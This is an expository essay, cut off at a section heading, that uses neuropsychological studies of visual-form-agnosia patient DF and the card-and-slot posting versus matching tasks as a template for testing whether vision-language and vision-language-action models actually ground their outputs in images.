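# Testing whether multimodal models see what they describe: the card-and-slot dissociation in patient DF as a template

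## Patient DF and the question about machine vision

Neuropsychologists have published decades of studies of patient DF, a Scottish woman who lost the ability to see the shape and tilt of things after carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988. She could not say how a slot in front of her was tilted, or show its tilt by turning a card in her hand. But when she had to put the card through the slot, she turned it to the right angle and it went in. The psychologists who tested her concluded that the brain uses vision in two separable ways, one for perceiving objects and one for acting on them.

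A similar comparison may be useful for vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text. Given a photograph and a question, a VLM usually returns a fluent, plausible description. But much of what photographs contain is predictable, so a model can easily produce plausible text about them without using the picture. A good test would separate a model whose output depends on the image from one that only produces likely words. DF's case is a promising template because her examiners had a related problem. Whether she seemed able to see the slot depended on what they asked her to do about it.

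### The accident and what it left

DF had turned 34 a few days earlier and was taking a shower in a newly renovated cottage when fumes from a badly vented water heater nearly asphyxiated her, as Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, tell the story. Her partner found her unconscious and got her to hospital. Goodale and Milner, in *Unconscious Vision*, add that she came round about a day later and at first seemed totally blind, apart from telling light from dark. (Melvyn Goodale and David Milner are the two psychologists most closely associated with her case.)

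Over the next few days her sight partly returned. She could again tell what colour things were and even what they were made of, but not what shape they were. She recognised her partner only when he wore a pullover in a familiar, distinctive colour. Once she could see the fine hairs on her mother's hand but could not tell that it was a hand. Some months later, in the laboratory at St Andrews, she could not tell a square from a triangle. Whitwell and colleagues report that she also could not tell a square block of wood from an oblong one with the same surface area.

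DF's condition is called visual form agnosia, an inability to perceive the shape, size or orientation of objects by sight despite largely intact visual acuity, colour vision and knowledge of objects. The first full report on her, *Perception and action in 'visual form agnosia'* (Milner, Perrett and colleagues, 1991), describes her acuity, colour vision, recognition by touch and intelligence as largely intact.

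DF became famous for an ability that Goodale and Milner discovered by accident. To show a colleague how severe her deficit was, they held up a pencil and asked her whether it was vertical, horizontal or diagonal. She knew it was yellow, but her guesses about its orientation were no better than chance. Then she asked for a closer look, and as she reached for the pencil, her hand turned to match its angle. The same thing happened when they tried another angle.

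Experimenters followed up this episode with a card-and-slot test. Milner (2017), in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, describes the apparatus as an upright disc with a large slot, which the experimenters set at random angles. DF's reports of the angle had little or no relation to the real one. Yet she had no difficulty reaching out to put her hand or a card through the slot, and video recordings showed her hand starting to rotate the right way as soon as it left the starting position. Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*, confirmed the contrast with measurements of her hand. The two tasks are now usually called posting (putting the card through the slot), which DF could do, and matching (turning the card to show the slot's tilt, without posting it), which she could not.

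### Two uses of vision

Goodale and Milner's explanation, first set out in *Separate visual pathways for perception and action* (1992), is the two visual systems hypothesis. Visual signals reach the cortex mainly in the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head, and two broad pathways lead forward from there. According to the hypothesis, the ventral stream, which runs to the lower part of the temporal lobe, serves visual perception, which includes recognising objects, remembering them and knowing what is present. The dorsal stream, which runs up to the posterior parietal lobe, serves the visual control of action, such as turning the wrist or opening the fingers to the right width as the hand moves toward an object.

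This revised an older idea. In 1982 Ungerleider and Mishkin had proposed that one of the two pathways processes what an object is and the other where it is. In *The Visual Brain in Action*, Milner and Goodale (1998) argue that both pathways process size, shape and orientation, but for different purposes. Their version, unlike the older one, makes sense of DF, who could use the tilt of a slot, a property of the object, to guide her hand but could not judge it.

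The two pathways cooperate in a healthy brain. Goodale and Milner compare them to a human operator and a half-autonomous robot on a distant planet, where the operator chooses a rock and the robot works out how to pick it up. In DF, on this account, the operator can no longer see the rocks' shapes, but the robot's guidance still works. Her brain scans fit this account reasonably well. Whitwell and colleagues report that the lateral occipital cortex, a ventral area that processes object shape, was destroyed on both sides of her brain, while most of the primary visual cortex was spared. They also report some damage in her dorsal stream, so her case does not perfectly isolate the effects of ventral damage.

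Patients with optic ataxia, which follows damage to the posterior parietal lobe, have roughly the opposite problem to DF's. They reach or grasp inaccurately under visual guidance but can still describe what they see. Cavina-Pratesi, Connolly and Milner (2013), in *Optic ataxia as a model*, note that the misreaching is worst for objects to the side of where the patient is looking. Some patients also turn their hand wrongly as they reach into a tilted slot, but have comparatively little difficulty reporting the tilt.

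### Why "she sees but cannot name" is wrong

A popular summary of the case is that DF sees things but cannot name them. That describes a different kind of patient.

Neurologists have long divided visual agnosia, the failure to recognise things by sight despite adequate eyesight, language and general ability, into two kinds. In associative agnosia, the patient perceives an object's form but cannot connect it to its meaning. Such patients can describe how an object looks and sketch it accurately, but cannot give its name or purpose. Oliveira, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing higher-order visual functions*, repeat an old phrase for this, a perception "stripped of its meaning". In apperceptive agnosia, the patient fails at an earlier stage, in building up the perceived form. DF has apperceptive agnosia, so "perception without recognition", a fair description of the associative kind,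 does not fit her well. She lacks the perception of form itself but can still use vision to control her actions.

The usual way to distinguish apperceptive from associative agnosia is to ask patients to copy or match what they see, which requires perceiving form but not naming it. According to Haigh, Robinson and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiation of Types of Visual Agnosia Using EEG*, apperceptive patients fail at both tasks, while associative patients can do both. Real cases are less clear-cut. One of their own patients, SM, injured his right temporal lobe in a car accident. He has 20/20 vision, judges the length and orientation of lines normally and copies drawings of whole scenes, yet has trouble recognising objects and faces. They place him somewhere between the associative type and an intermediate one. They also note a debate about whether visual form agnosia is a separate condition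 from apperceptive agnosia, but the argument here does not depend on the label.

DF's results on this kind of test leave little doubt. Her copies of line drawings looked almost nothing like the originals. When asked to draw the same objects from memory, she produced recognisable pictures, though she could not recognise them when she saw them later. So she knew what the objects looked like and could draw them. She could also identify objects by touch, which shows that she could name them. With her eyes closed, she could use her fingers to show how wide five centimetres is as accurately as people with normal sight. But Whitwell and colleagues found that she did much worse when she had to show the width of a block directly in front of her.

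DF failed the matching task even though it required no words and she only had to turn a card in her hand to match the slot's angle. Her problem was therefore not one of naming, and a test for models based on her case has to do more than replace sentences with nonverbal answers, such as marking a point or drawing a line.

A response channel is the form in which a system gives its answer, such as words, a matching adjustment or a movement. DF failed both when she described a slot's orientation in words and when she turned a card to match it, yet she could post the same card through the same slot with the same hand. The outward similarity of two channels therefore does not establish whether the same processes drive them. Changing the output format is not enough to make a card-slot test, because the experimenter also needs some reason to think that the new channel could draw on visual information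 differently.

A second mistake in the popular summary is the assumption that a patient who names an object correctly must have seen its shape. DF often made intelligent guesses. Lederer, Fimm and colleagues (2025), in *Differential affection of the visual information sub-streams*, recall that she described a screwdriver as long, black and thin, and that she could slowly work out what an object was from such features. Their own patient, a man called AC who has a similar agnosia after a cardiac arrest, shows how far such guessing can go. They showed him everyday objects, half in their natural colours and half painted matt black, with size and shape matched between the two sets. AC named all 26 naturally coloured objects but only four of the 26 black ones. He thought a black-painted apple was perhaps some kind of fruit, but more likely a ball with a stem.

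AC's case differs from DF's (he could match the orientation of his hand to a slot, for one thing). But an examiner who tested him only with the coloured objects would have missed his difficulty with shape. His score was perfect, and his answers were based on seeing the objects in front of him. Painting the objects black revealed that he had been using little of their shape.

### How a model gets from a picture to words

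A typical VLM consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model, according to *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), a report on an openly released family of such models.

In the common design described in *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), the vision encoder cuts the picture into small square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each patch into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. With patches of that size, a picture 224 pixels square gives 14 × 14 = 196 vectors. Further layers then add information from the other patches to each vector, so the vector for a bit of dark edge can come to reflect that the edge belongs to a slot. Vo calls the resulting vectors visual tokens.

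The projector is a small network that converts visual tokens into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the picture as extra input alongside the user's question.

The language model then writes the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. With $\mathbf{v}$ standing for the visual tokens, the probability it computes at each step is

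$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{question and words so far}, \mathbf{v}).$$

Multiplying these probabilities together, one for each token, gives the probability of the whole answer.

In this formula, each new token can depend on the picture and on the words so far, including the user's question. The formula does not fix how much weight either one gets. If the picture had no influence, the formula would reduce to $p(\text{next token} \mid \text{question and words so far})$, which is an ordinary language model. Such models write very fluent descriptions without any image input.

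The usual order of training gives some reason to worry about this. According to *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), builders typically start from a language model already trained on text. They first adjust only the projector, keeping the language model frozen, and then train both on instructions about images. In both stages, the objective is to predict the text that goes with the picture. When the earlier words are enough to predict the next one, that objective does little to train the model to use the picture. Some systems are trained differently, such as *Qwen-VLA* (2026), whose backbone learned from images and text together in a single network. That may well reduce the problem, but the objective still rewards a correct word whether or not the model used the picture to predict it.

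A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Many recent VLAs consist of a vision-language model (VLM) with one added part. In *ScaleVLA* (2026), a VLM backbone with 552 billion parameters encodes the images and the instruction. A separate action head uses this encoding and the robot's current state to produce a short run of continuous movements. The action head starts from random values and learns from robot demonstrations, while the backbone supplies what it learned from pictures and text.

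The action head generates movements with a method called flow matching, rather than writing them out as words. It starts from random noise and adjusts it in several small steps towards a movement that suits the situation. At each step the network gets the current noisy movement, the step number and the backbone's vectors, and computes which way to adjust the movement.

A VLA has something like DF's two channels, since one part can produce words and another produces movements. But DF's dorsal stream has its own supply of visual signals, some of which bypass the primary visual cortex. In the two robot policies that *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines, the action part gets the scene only through the VLM backbone, so it cannot recover the tilt of the slot if the backbone loses it. If the backbone keeps the tilt but the words fail to express it, the movement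 might still be right, and the robot would then look much like DF.

### Likely words and seen slots

Suppose someone shows a VLM a photograph of a front door and asks how the letterbox slot is oriented. The model correctly answers "horizontal". But if 90 per cent of the slots in the test photographs are horizontal, a program that always answers "horizontal" without opening the image file scores 90 per cent. If the model scores 92 per cent, the two-point difference is hard to interpret, and the model's fluent description of brass fittings and peeling paint does not help.

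The property that the score fails to measure is visual grounding, which here means dependence of an output on the relevant content of the image, so that changing that content changes the output accordingly. (Researchers also use "grounding" for a narrower task, finding the region of a picture that a phrase refers to. Vo uses it in that sense as well as in the broader one.) In terms of the formula, take two pictures that differ only in the tilt of the slot, with visual tokens $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{v}'$. If

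$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \mathbf{v}) = p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \mathbf{v}')$$

for every possible answer, then the answer is not grounded in the tilt, however often it happens to be correct. A difference between the two sides is necessary for grounding but does not suffice, because the answer also has to move to the new tilt. A model that switches from "horizontal" to "vertical" when the slot turns by ten degrees has reacted to something, but not in the right way.

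Grounding in this sense is specific to an output and a feature, so a system can have it for one combination and lack it for another. AC's naming depended heavily on colour and only weakly on shape. A VLM might likewise report the colour of the door from the picture and the tilt of the slot from patterns in its training data, in the same sentence and the same confident tone. The extreme case is a mirage, a confident description of an image that nobody supplied.

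Robots can go wrong in the same way. If the slot was horizontal in nearly every demonstration, a vision-language-action (VLA) model can learn a movement that posts cards into horizontal slots, and it will succeed only while the slot stays horizontal.

One might hope to skip all this and look inside the model with a probe. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a given property from a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer. The simplest kind takes the list of activations $\mathbf{h}$ at some layer, computes $W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$ to get one score for each possible tilt, and picks the tilt with the highest score. The researcher fits $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ on pictures whose tilt is known and checks the probe on new ones.

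Haigh and colleagues did something similar with people. They recorded electrical activity from 128 scalp electrodes while their patients looked at six kinds of flickering checkerboard, and trained classifiers to tell from the recordings which kind was on the screen. For SM, the classifiers did well at first and poorly after about half a second. For JW, a patient with apperceptive agnosia and damage to the earliest visual areas, they were already less accurate than for healthy people at around a tenth of a second. SM's early visual signals therefore carried information about the patterns, even though he has trouble recognising objects. A successful probe shows that information is present somewhere in a system, but behavioural tests are needed to find out whether anything the system says or does depends on it.

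DF described the slot poorly but acted on it well, so nobody was tempted to credit her with more perception than she had. VLMs raise the opposite worry, that their impressive descriptions may not be based on the image. It would therefore be a mistake to look for a model that behaves like DF and treat the resemblance as the result. The part of her case that carries over is the procedure. The experimenters set one feature, the slot's tilt, at random, so that general knowledge about slots could not predict it. They then kept the scene the same, changed the task, and recorded which of her responses followed the tilt. A VLM's fluent description can come from the image or from learned patterns in text, and for an ordinary photograph the two will often produce the same words, so a test needs a behaviour that distinguishes them.

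## How the card-slot task separates two uses of vision

The card-slot task is a good test because posting and matching use the same slot, card and hand, require no words, and differ mainly in why the person turns the card. Blurred vision or a stiff wrist would impair both, so neither problem can explain why someone does well on one and badly on the other.

In 1991 Goodale and colleagues called the guidance of DF's hand and fingers "strikingly accurate". Later experimenters rebuilt the task to find out how much of that accuracy came from seeing the slot at the moment of posting.

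### Posting with clouded goggles

Hesse and Schenk (2014), in *Delayed action does not always require the ventral stream*, tested DF at age 57 alongside ten healthy women of about the same age. The slot was 12 cm long and 3 cm wide, cut into a wooden disc on an upright panel. It was either vertical or tilted 22.5, 45 or 67.5 degrees clockwise. The card was a plastic square, 8 cm on each side and 1 cm thick, and it started every trial horizontal. The slot was never horizontal, so participants had to turn the card on every trial.

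Between trials the participants' goggles turned cloudy. The experimenter took the disc off the panel, turned it in the air and put it back, even when the angle was to stay the same, so that participants could not use the sounds to infer the angle. Then the goggles cleared for 1.5 seconds and the participant looked at the slot. A tone signaled the participant to move.

After that, the participants' view depended on the block of trials. In one block the goggles stayed clear throughout. In another they clouded over as soon as the card left its resting place, and in another at the tone. In the hardest block they clouded over after the first look, and the tone came three seconds later, so the participants had to post the card from memory. Each block had 32 trials, eight for each angle of the slot.

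The timing mattered because Goodale and Milner had added to their theory the claim that the dorsal stream works in real time and keeps no lasting record of what it processes. If the target disappears before the brain programs the movement, the hand has to rely on a stored percept from the ventral stream. DF has no such percept of the slot's tilt. On this view, she should post the card normally when the slot stays in sight until her hand moves, and badly when it vanishes at the tone or earlier.

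For matching, the participants moved the card to a green paper cross to the right of the slot and turned it to the slot's angle. They could see the slot and their hand the whole time, so matching had the best viewing conditions.

Hesse and Schenk tracked the card's angle with two infrared markers on its front edge. When DF posted the card, they took the reading 2 cm short of the slot, before a collision with the panel could correct the angle. They also checked that she had not begun turning the card during her first look. At the start of the movement, the card's average angle was between 88.1 and 89.5 degrees from vertical, whatever the angle of the slot.

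DF posted the card successfully in all four viewing conditions. Her errors did not differ significantly from the controls' in any of them, and with reduced vision they tended to be a little smaller than average. In matching, with everything in view, her absolute error was roughly 14 control standard deviations from the controls' average (t(9) = 13.7). The bias and variability of her matches were also far outside the normal range.

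This supports the split between posting and matching but counts against the real-time claim, because DF could post accurately three seconds after she last saw the slot.

Earlier work on grasping had seemed to show that a delay impairs DF's actions. Whitwell and colleagues report in their review of her case that when an object disappeared and DF had to show two seconds later how she would have picked it up, her hand no longer opened in proportion to the object's width. Healthy people can still do this after 30 seconds. A general memory problem does not explain the result, because she opened her hand wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry. But Hesse and Schenk point out that the task combined a delay with pantomime, a pretended action toward something that is not there, and DF often has trouble with pantomime even without a delay. In their posting experiment, pantomime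 in the form of matching greatly impaired her performance, while a delay alone did not.

### A slot with nothing behind it

Posting gives feedback that matching does not. A card at the wrong angle hits the panel, so the person can feel the mistake and adjust on the next trial. Hesse and Schenk removed this feedback by replacing the wooden slot with a white bar on a computer monitor, so that the card hit the glass on every trial, whether its angle was right or wrong. DF still did as well as the controls, both when her goggles clouded over at the start of the movement and when they clouded over three seconds before the tone.

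She did worse in another version, in which the bar vanished but the monitor, the room and her own hand stayed in view. After three seconds her average error was about 10 degrees, compared with less than 6 for the controls. The controls were more accurate when the surroundings were visible, presumably because they remembered the bar's position relative to the edges of the screen. DF tended not to improve. Hesse and Schenk think she cannot use landmarks of this kind, though they admit the experiment does not quite prove it. The surroundings and the moving hand always appeared and disappeared together, so the controls may have benefited from watching their hands instead.

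DF could also have put the slot's angle into words. She might have thought "two o'clock" when she saw the slot and then remembered the phrase, which would explain why the delay did not impair her performance. Hesse and Schenk doubt this because, on Goodale and Milner's theory, the dorsal stream can guide direct movements but cannot supply information for arbitrary codes. But if DF did use this strategy, that would count against the theory, so the theory is a weak reason to rule the strategy out. A better reason is that silently naming the angle would also have helped her in the matching task, which she failed badly.

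DF may have prepared differently for the delayed trials, since each block had only one viewing condition and she knew which to expect. Hesse and Schenk report pilot data in which they mixed three of the conditions at random, including the one where the slot vanished at the tone, and DF was still as accurate as the controls. They did not include the three-second delay, so the question remains open for long delays.

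### Efron blocks and the opening of the hand

Grasping provides a companion test, with width in place of tilt. As a hand reaches for an object, the finger and thumb first open wider than the object and then close on it. The widest opening depends on the object's width, roughly as

$$A = a + b\,w,$$

where $w$ is the width, $A$ is the widest opening, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to a person's movements. The slope $b$ measures grip scaling. A slope of 0.5 means that the hand opens half a millimetre wider for each extra millimetre of object, and a slope of zero means that width has no effect. The perceptual half of the test works the same way, except that the person keeps the hand where it is and shows the object's width with finger and thumb.

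If a wider object is also bigger overall, a person can judge its width without seeing its shape. The psychologist Robert Efron avoided this problem by using flat blocks that vary in length and width but have the same surface area, colour, texture and weight. Efron had studied a man known as Mr S, whose problems closely resembled DF's, according to *One brain*, an article by Milner and Goodale for the British Psychological Society.

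In *DF's Visual Brain in Action*, Whitwell, Milner and colleagues used three such blocks, measuring 2 by 12.5 cm, 3.5 by 7 cm and 5 by 5 cm. They coated the blocks with glowing paint and showed them in a darkened room to remove clues from the surroundings. When DF picked the blocks up, her slope was 0.38, against an average of 0.65 for 24 healthy women. When she tried to show their width, her slope was 0.06, no better than chance, against the controls' average of 0.95.

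The same experiment also included objects less carefully controlled for size. DF's estimates for three cylinders of equal height but different diameters had a slope of 0.65. She still did worse than the controls, but anyone who had tested her only with cylinders might have concluded that her perception of width was merely weak. Whitwell and colleagues think she was judging the cylinders' overall size, which increased with diameter.

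### Does touch do the work?

The cylinders came from an experiment by Thomas Schenk, who has challenged Goodale and Milner's reading of DF in several papers. In *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF* (2012), Schenk points out that when DF grasps an object, she can feel how wide it is and correct her next attempt. She gets no such feedback when she shows an object's width in the air. Her vision for size may therefore be poor in both tasks, with touch making up for it in grasping.

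Schenk used a mirror to test whether vision alone set the opening of DF's hand. DF saw a cylinder reflected in the mirror and reached behind it to where the cylinder appeared to be. Her grip scaling was normal when a matching cylinder stood there, but disappeared when her fingers closed on air. She saw the same kind of image in both cases, so the result is a serious problem for the claim that vision alone was responsible.

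Whitwell and colleagues responded by placing the same 4.8 cm wide cylinder behind the mirror on every trial, while the cylinder seen in the mirror was 3.5, 4.8 or 6 cm across. DF's fingers now touched something at the end of each grasp, but what they felt did not vary with the width she had just seen. If she had been relying on touch to correct her grip, it should have stopped scaling with that width. The table gives her slopes with the cylinders.

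| Task with cylinders | DF's slope | Controls' average slope |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping in direct view | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Grasping behind the mirror, felt and seen widths equal | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Grasping behind the mirror, felt width always 4.8 cm | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Showing the diameter with finger and thumb | 0.65 | 1.03 |

Scaling weakened when the felt width stayed constant, but it also weakened in the controls, whose hands were adapting to the cylinder they kept touching. DF's slope of 0.22 was reliably above zero and not significantly below the controls'. Her scaling could not have come from setting her grip by the previous object, because each cylinder was equally likely to follow any of the three.

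In a further test, Whitwell and colleagues added touch to the perceptual task by letting DF pick up each Efron block immediately after she showed its width. This should have improved her judgements if touch were what she had lacked, but her slope over 30 trials was 0.08, about as bad as before.

They still had to explain why DF's grip scaling disappeared when there was nothing to touch. They argue that the dorsal stream fully controls a grasp only if the hand touches something at the end of it. Otherwise the person is pantomiming, which depends on the form perception that DF lacks. *The "What" and "How" of Pantomime Actions* also treats Schenk's empty condition as a pantomime task. Data from healthy people give this explanation some independent support, which matters because it could look like an exception added to save the theory. When Schenk's controls had nothing to touch, their slopes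 became steeper, closer to those people produce when they show a width in the air. *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia* (Whitwell, Ganel and colleagues, 2015) also reports that removing touch from an otherwise natural grasp makes it look like a pantomime.

Schenk mixed trials with and without a cylinder behind the mirror, and reported that occasional touch changed DF's scaling more than the controls'. Whitwell and Buckingham, in *Reframing the action and perception dissociation in DF*, objected that the statistic reflected a large drop in the controls' scaling more than any improvement in DF's. In another of Schenk's conditions, DF could feel a cylinder of the right width, but in a different place from the one she saw, and her scaling failed again. This counts against the idea that accurate touch is enough to restore her scaling, although Schenk could reply that DF needs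 touch and vision to agree about where her fingers end up.

On balance, the strong version of the touch explanation fails. DF's hand followed the width she saw even when touch could not have informed it. Hesse and Schenk's monitor experiment points the same way for posting, and they write that Schenk never meant touch to explain everything DF can do. A narrower claim still holds, and it matters to anyone copying the task. Contact at the end of a movement can change how people carry it out, even if the contact gives no information about the answer. Hesse and Schenk's matching task ended beside the slot, with no slot or screen for the card to meet, so it differed from posting in contact as well as purpose.

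### Distances from the hand and distances between things

An earlier challenge, Schenk's *An allocentric rather than perceptual deficit in patient DF* (2006), concerns another difference between the two halves of such tests. Reaching for an object requires knowing where it is relative to one's own body (egocentric information), while judging a scene often requires knowing how its parts relate to one another (allocentric information). Schenk suggested that DF has lost the use of allocentric information, and that she seems to fail at perception only because perceptual tests usually require it.

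The experiment separated the two factors by having DF and ten healthy women do a judging task and a pointing task, each in two forms. In one form of the judging task, two dots appeared on either side of a cross, and the participant said which was closer to it. In the other, there was no cross, and she said which dot was closer to the tip of her unseen finger. In the simpler form of the pointing task, she moved her finger from a starting point to a dot. In the harder form, she saw a cross and a dot, and had to move her finger from its starting point in the same direction and by the same distance as from the cross to the dot, to a place where there was nothing to see.

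The table gives the t values comparing DF with the controls. Larger numbers mean a worse performance by DF.

| Task | Relative to her hand | Relative to a cross |
|---|---|---|
| Judging which dot is closer | 1.68 | 22.92 |
| Pointing | 0.52 | 9.94 |

DF did badly in both tasks when she had to relate things to the cross, but did not differ significantly from the controls when she could relate them to her hand. Schenk concluded that her performance depended on the kind of spatial information, not the kind of response. Schenk also tested her with the same displays and found no sign of simultanagnosia, a difficulty in seeing more than one object at a time, which would have made the cross and the dots hard to compare.

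The strength of the result depends mostly on one cell of the table. Goodale and Milner can accept that DF failed to point relative to the cross, because she was aiming at an empty place, which on their view is pantomime and needs perception. They would not expect her to do well on a purely perceptual judgement. Schenk found that she did when she judged dots relative to her finger, but her t value of 1.68 corresponds to p = 0.063, just short of the usual threshold for an impairment. With only ten controls, that is weak evidence that she was normal, though 1.68 is far smaller than 22.92.

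The account works naturally for distances but less clearly for tilt, since a slot leaning 45 degrees from vertical leans by the same amount relative to an upright viewer wherever she holds the card. If DF had that angle available relative to her own body, she should have been able to use it when holding the card a few centimetres to the right of the slot. Schenk's experiment with dots did not test this. Even so, Frith (2025), in *Sharing the World*, builds on the finding to link allocentric representation with conscious experience of shape.

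### How normal is the posting?

The early descriptions of DF made her actions sound normal. *20 years later* (Himmelbach, Boehme and Karnath, 2012) compared her results from those first studies with results from 20 new healthy controls, using statistical tests that did not exist in 1991. According to the 2014 review by Whitwell and colleagues, the comparison showed that DF's grip scaling with rectangular blocks was within the normal range. Her posting was slightly but significantly worse than the controls', and she chose less stable places to put her fingers on smooth, pebble-like shapes. Her perceptual performance was so much worse than her actions that the gap still met a formal criterion for a strong dissociation.

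Hesse and Schenk found no significant deficit in posting. The two results are compatible because they come from different sessions with different equipment, and a comparison with ten controls can easily miss a small deficit that one with twenty would reveal. When Whitwell and colleagues pooled several studies of grasping with Efron blocks, they also found a small deficit. DF's slopes were modestly but significantly shallower than the controls', although single studies had often failed to show this. It would be safer to call her actions fairly good than normal.

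DF's visually guided actions are also good only under certain conditions. *The perception and prehension of objects oriented in the depth plane* (1996) reports that her actions toward objects tilted in depth were worse when she used only one eye. She apparently has few of the other visual cues that healthy people can use instead.

In *Impaired peripheral reaching and on-line corrections in patient DF*, Rossit, Harvey and colleagues found more serious problems. They had DF point at targets up to 20 degrees to the left or right. She was as accurate as the six controls when she could look at the target, but when she had to keep her eyes on a central point, her finger landed too close to that point, and the error was larger for targets further out. This is the standard sign of optic ataxia, the disorder that is supposed to be the opposite of hers.

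In another test, the target jumped 6.5 cm sideways just as DF's finger started to move. Healthy people usually bent their reach toward the new position within 250 to 300 milliseconds. None of DF's corrections appeared within 400 milliseconds, and she often finished the reach to the old position before starting a second one. Her corrections were still late when the experimenters let her move her eyes freely, and general slowness did not fully explain the delay.

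These findings are less surprising given DF's brain scans, which show damage in her parieto-occipital cortex, an area of the dorsal stream involved in reaching, particularly to targets at the side. The most recent scans show damage on both sides of the brain. Whitwell and colleagues think the damage has grown since her first scan, in which they describe a lesion only on the left. Rossit and colleagues read the original 1991 report as already mentioning damage on both sides, so DF may have had this trouble for much longer than anyone noticed. They conclude that she is no longer an appropriate single case for testing how the brain divides perception from action.

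Whitwell and colleagues draw a milder conclusion. They note that another part of DF's dorsal stream, the anterior intraparietal sulcus, is active when she grasps objects, and that her reaching is worst away from the centre of her gaze. Rossit and colleagues reply that the sulcus is active mainly on the right, while healthy people who grasp with the right hand usually show more activity on the left. Whitwell and colleagues also cite a second patient, JS, with different ventral damage and a similar gap between seeing form and grasping. A later defence of the case, *Still holding after all these years*, upholds the dissociation but describes DF's actions only as "relatively normal".

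Rossit and colleagues are right about the anatomy. DF has damage to both streams, so her case alone cannot show which stream does what, and she makes a poor contrast with patients who have optic ataxia. But the damage does not explain the card-slot result. Injury to a system for guiding movements should make posting worse, and posting is the task she does well. Regardless of her other damage, she turns her hand to match the slot's tilt when posting the card but not in the other task.

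### Building a stricter test

The disputes suggest several improvements to the task, and most of them are cheap.

The two halves should produce the same kind of output, measured in the same way, but this is hard to arrange. In the 1991 version, as Whitwell and colleagues describe it, DF matched by turning the card in place, without the reach that posting requires. Hesse and Schenk had her move the card in both halves, but the matching movement had no clear end point, so they needed a more complicated rule for when to read the angle. A monitor would allow a closer comparison. The participant could bring the card up to the glass in both halves, touching the bar in one and a blank area beside it in the other. The place of contact would still differ, but the movement and the final touch would be much more alike.

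Feedback should also be equally available, or equally uninformative, in both halves of the task, and the order of trials should prevent anyone from succeeding by repeating a correction from the previous trial. The same applies to a robot that receives a success signal after every attempt.

Varying the delay shows how long the information lasts and in what form. But the experimenter should do this without also removing the object, hiding the surroundings or turning the action into a pretence, since each of these can affect performance by itself. Mixing long and short delays at random also helps, because participants then can't prepare a special strategy for the long ones.

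Finally, the experimenter should record the size of each error as well as whether the card went in. Hesse and Schenk's slot was quite forgiving. A card 8 cm wide and 1 cm thick fits diagonally into a 3 cm gap as long as

$$8\sin\theta + \cos\theta \le 3,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between card and slot. This allows an error of nearly 15 degrees if the card is well centred. Now imagine someone who ignores the slot and always holds the card at 33.75 degrees, halfway through the range of angles. The card would be 11.25 degrees off for two of the four slots and 33.75 degrees off for the other two. It would go through on half the trials, with no help from vision.

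The choice of error measure also matters. If $e_i$ is the card's angle minus the slot's angle on trial $i$, the constant error is the average of $e_i$, with its sign, and the absolute error is the average of $|e_i|$. The imaginary participant's constant error is zero because the positive and negative errors cancel. The variable error, the spread of $e_i$, is also zero at any given slot angle because the card never moves. Of the three measures, only the absolute error, at 22.5 degrees, shows a problem. A plot of the card's angle against the slot's would also show it, as a flat line. A large absolute error can have many causes, including an unsteady hand, but a flat line means that turning the slot did not change the answer.

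## What a double dissociation shows

DF might have done worse at matching than at posting simply because matching is harder, in which case almost any damage to her vision would affect matching first. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk normally but cannot run. Both use the same knee, but running puts more strain on it.

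A single dissociation is a gap in one person's performance on two tasks. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, cites the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's example of an imagined patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This patient would give us no reason to think that the brain has a separate system for rare words, since rare words are harder to read anyway. Shallice calls this a resource artefact. One system does both tasks, and when damage leaves less of it working, the harder task suffers more.

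The usual remedy is to look for a second patient with the opposite problem. Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, was considering patients with temporal lobe damage who had trouble telling things apart by sight but not by touch. Sight's greater vulnerability to damage could explain that result, but it could not also explain a case in which damage somewhere else impaired touch and spared sight.

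### From two patients to two processes

Applied to the card and slot, the argument goes like this:

1. DF posts a card much better than she matches it.
2. Another patient matches, or describes, much better than she posts.
3. Both gaps are larger than one would expect to find in a healthy person.
4. Before their injuries, the two patients' visual systems had the same basic layout.
5. The injuries removed or weakened parts of that layout and did not add new ones.
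6. A shortage of one shared resource, worse in one patient than in the other, could not produce both patterns.

A double dissociation between posting and matching shows that at least one process matters more for posting than for matching, and at least one other matters more for matching.

Universality is the assumption that the two brains started out alike, and subtractivity is the assumption that damage only takes things away. Subtractivity still allows workarounds that use only surviving brain machinery in a new way, such as DF's habit of guessing what an object is from its colour.

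Suppose that a patient's scores for posting and matching depend only on how much of a shared resource she has left, in the same way for every patient, and that having more of it never lowers either score. If DF has at least as much of the resource as the other patient, she does at least as well on both tasks. If she has less, she does no better on either. So DF can't do better than the other patient at posting and worse at matching.

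This argument compares the patients with each other on each task. Shallice showed that comparing each patient's own two scores is not enough. Suppose that posting holds up well until most of a single system is gone and then collapses, while matching declines steadily. Two patients with different amounts of damage to that system could then appear to show a double dissociation. In an invented example, a patient with 30 per cent damage might score 95 on posting and 70 on matching, and a patient with 80 per cent damage might score 10 on posting and 20 on matching. Each patient does better on a different task, but the patient with less damage outscores the other on both. Ruling out this single-system explanation requires a crossover, in which each patient outscores the other on one of the tasks.

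Even a crossover supports only the modest conclusion above. The two tasks may share most of their machinery, or even all of it if posting depends more heavily on one part and matching on another. Davies therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, like most arguments in science, and denies that neuropsychologists ever had a special rule for inferring separate modules from double dissociations.

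### Measuring one patient against a few controls

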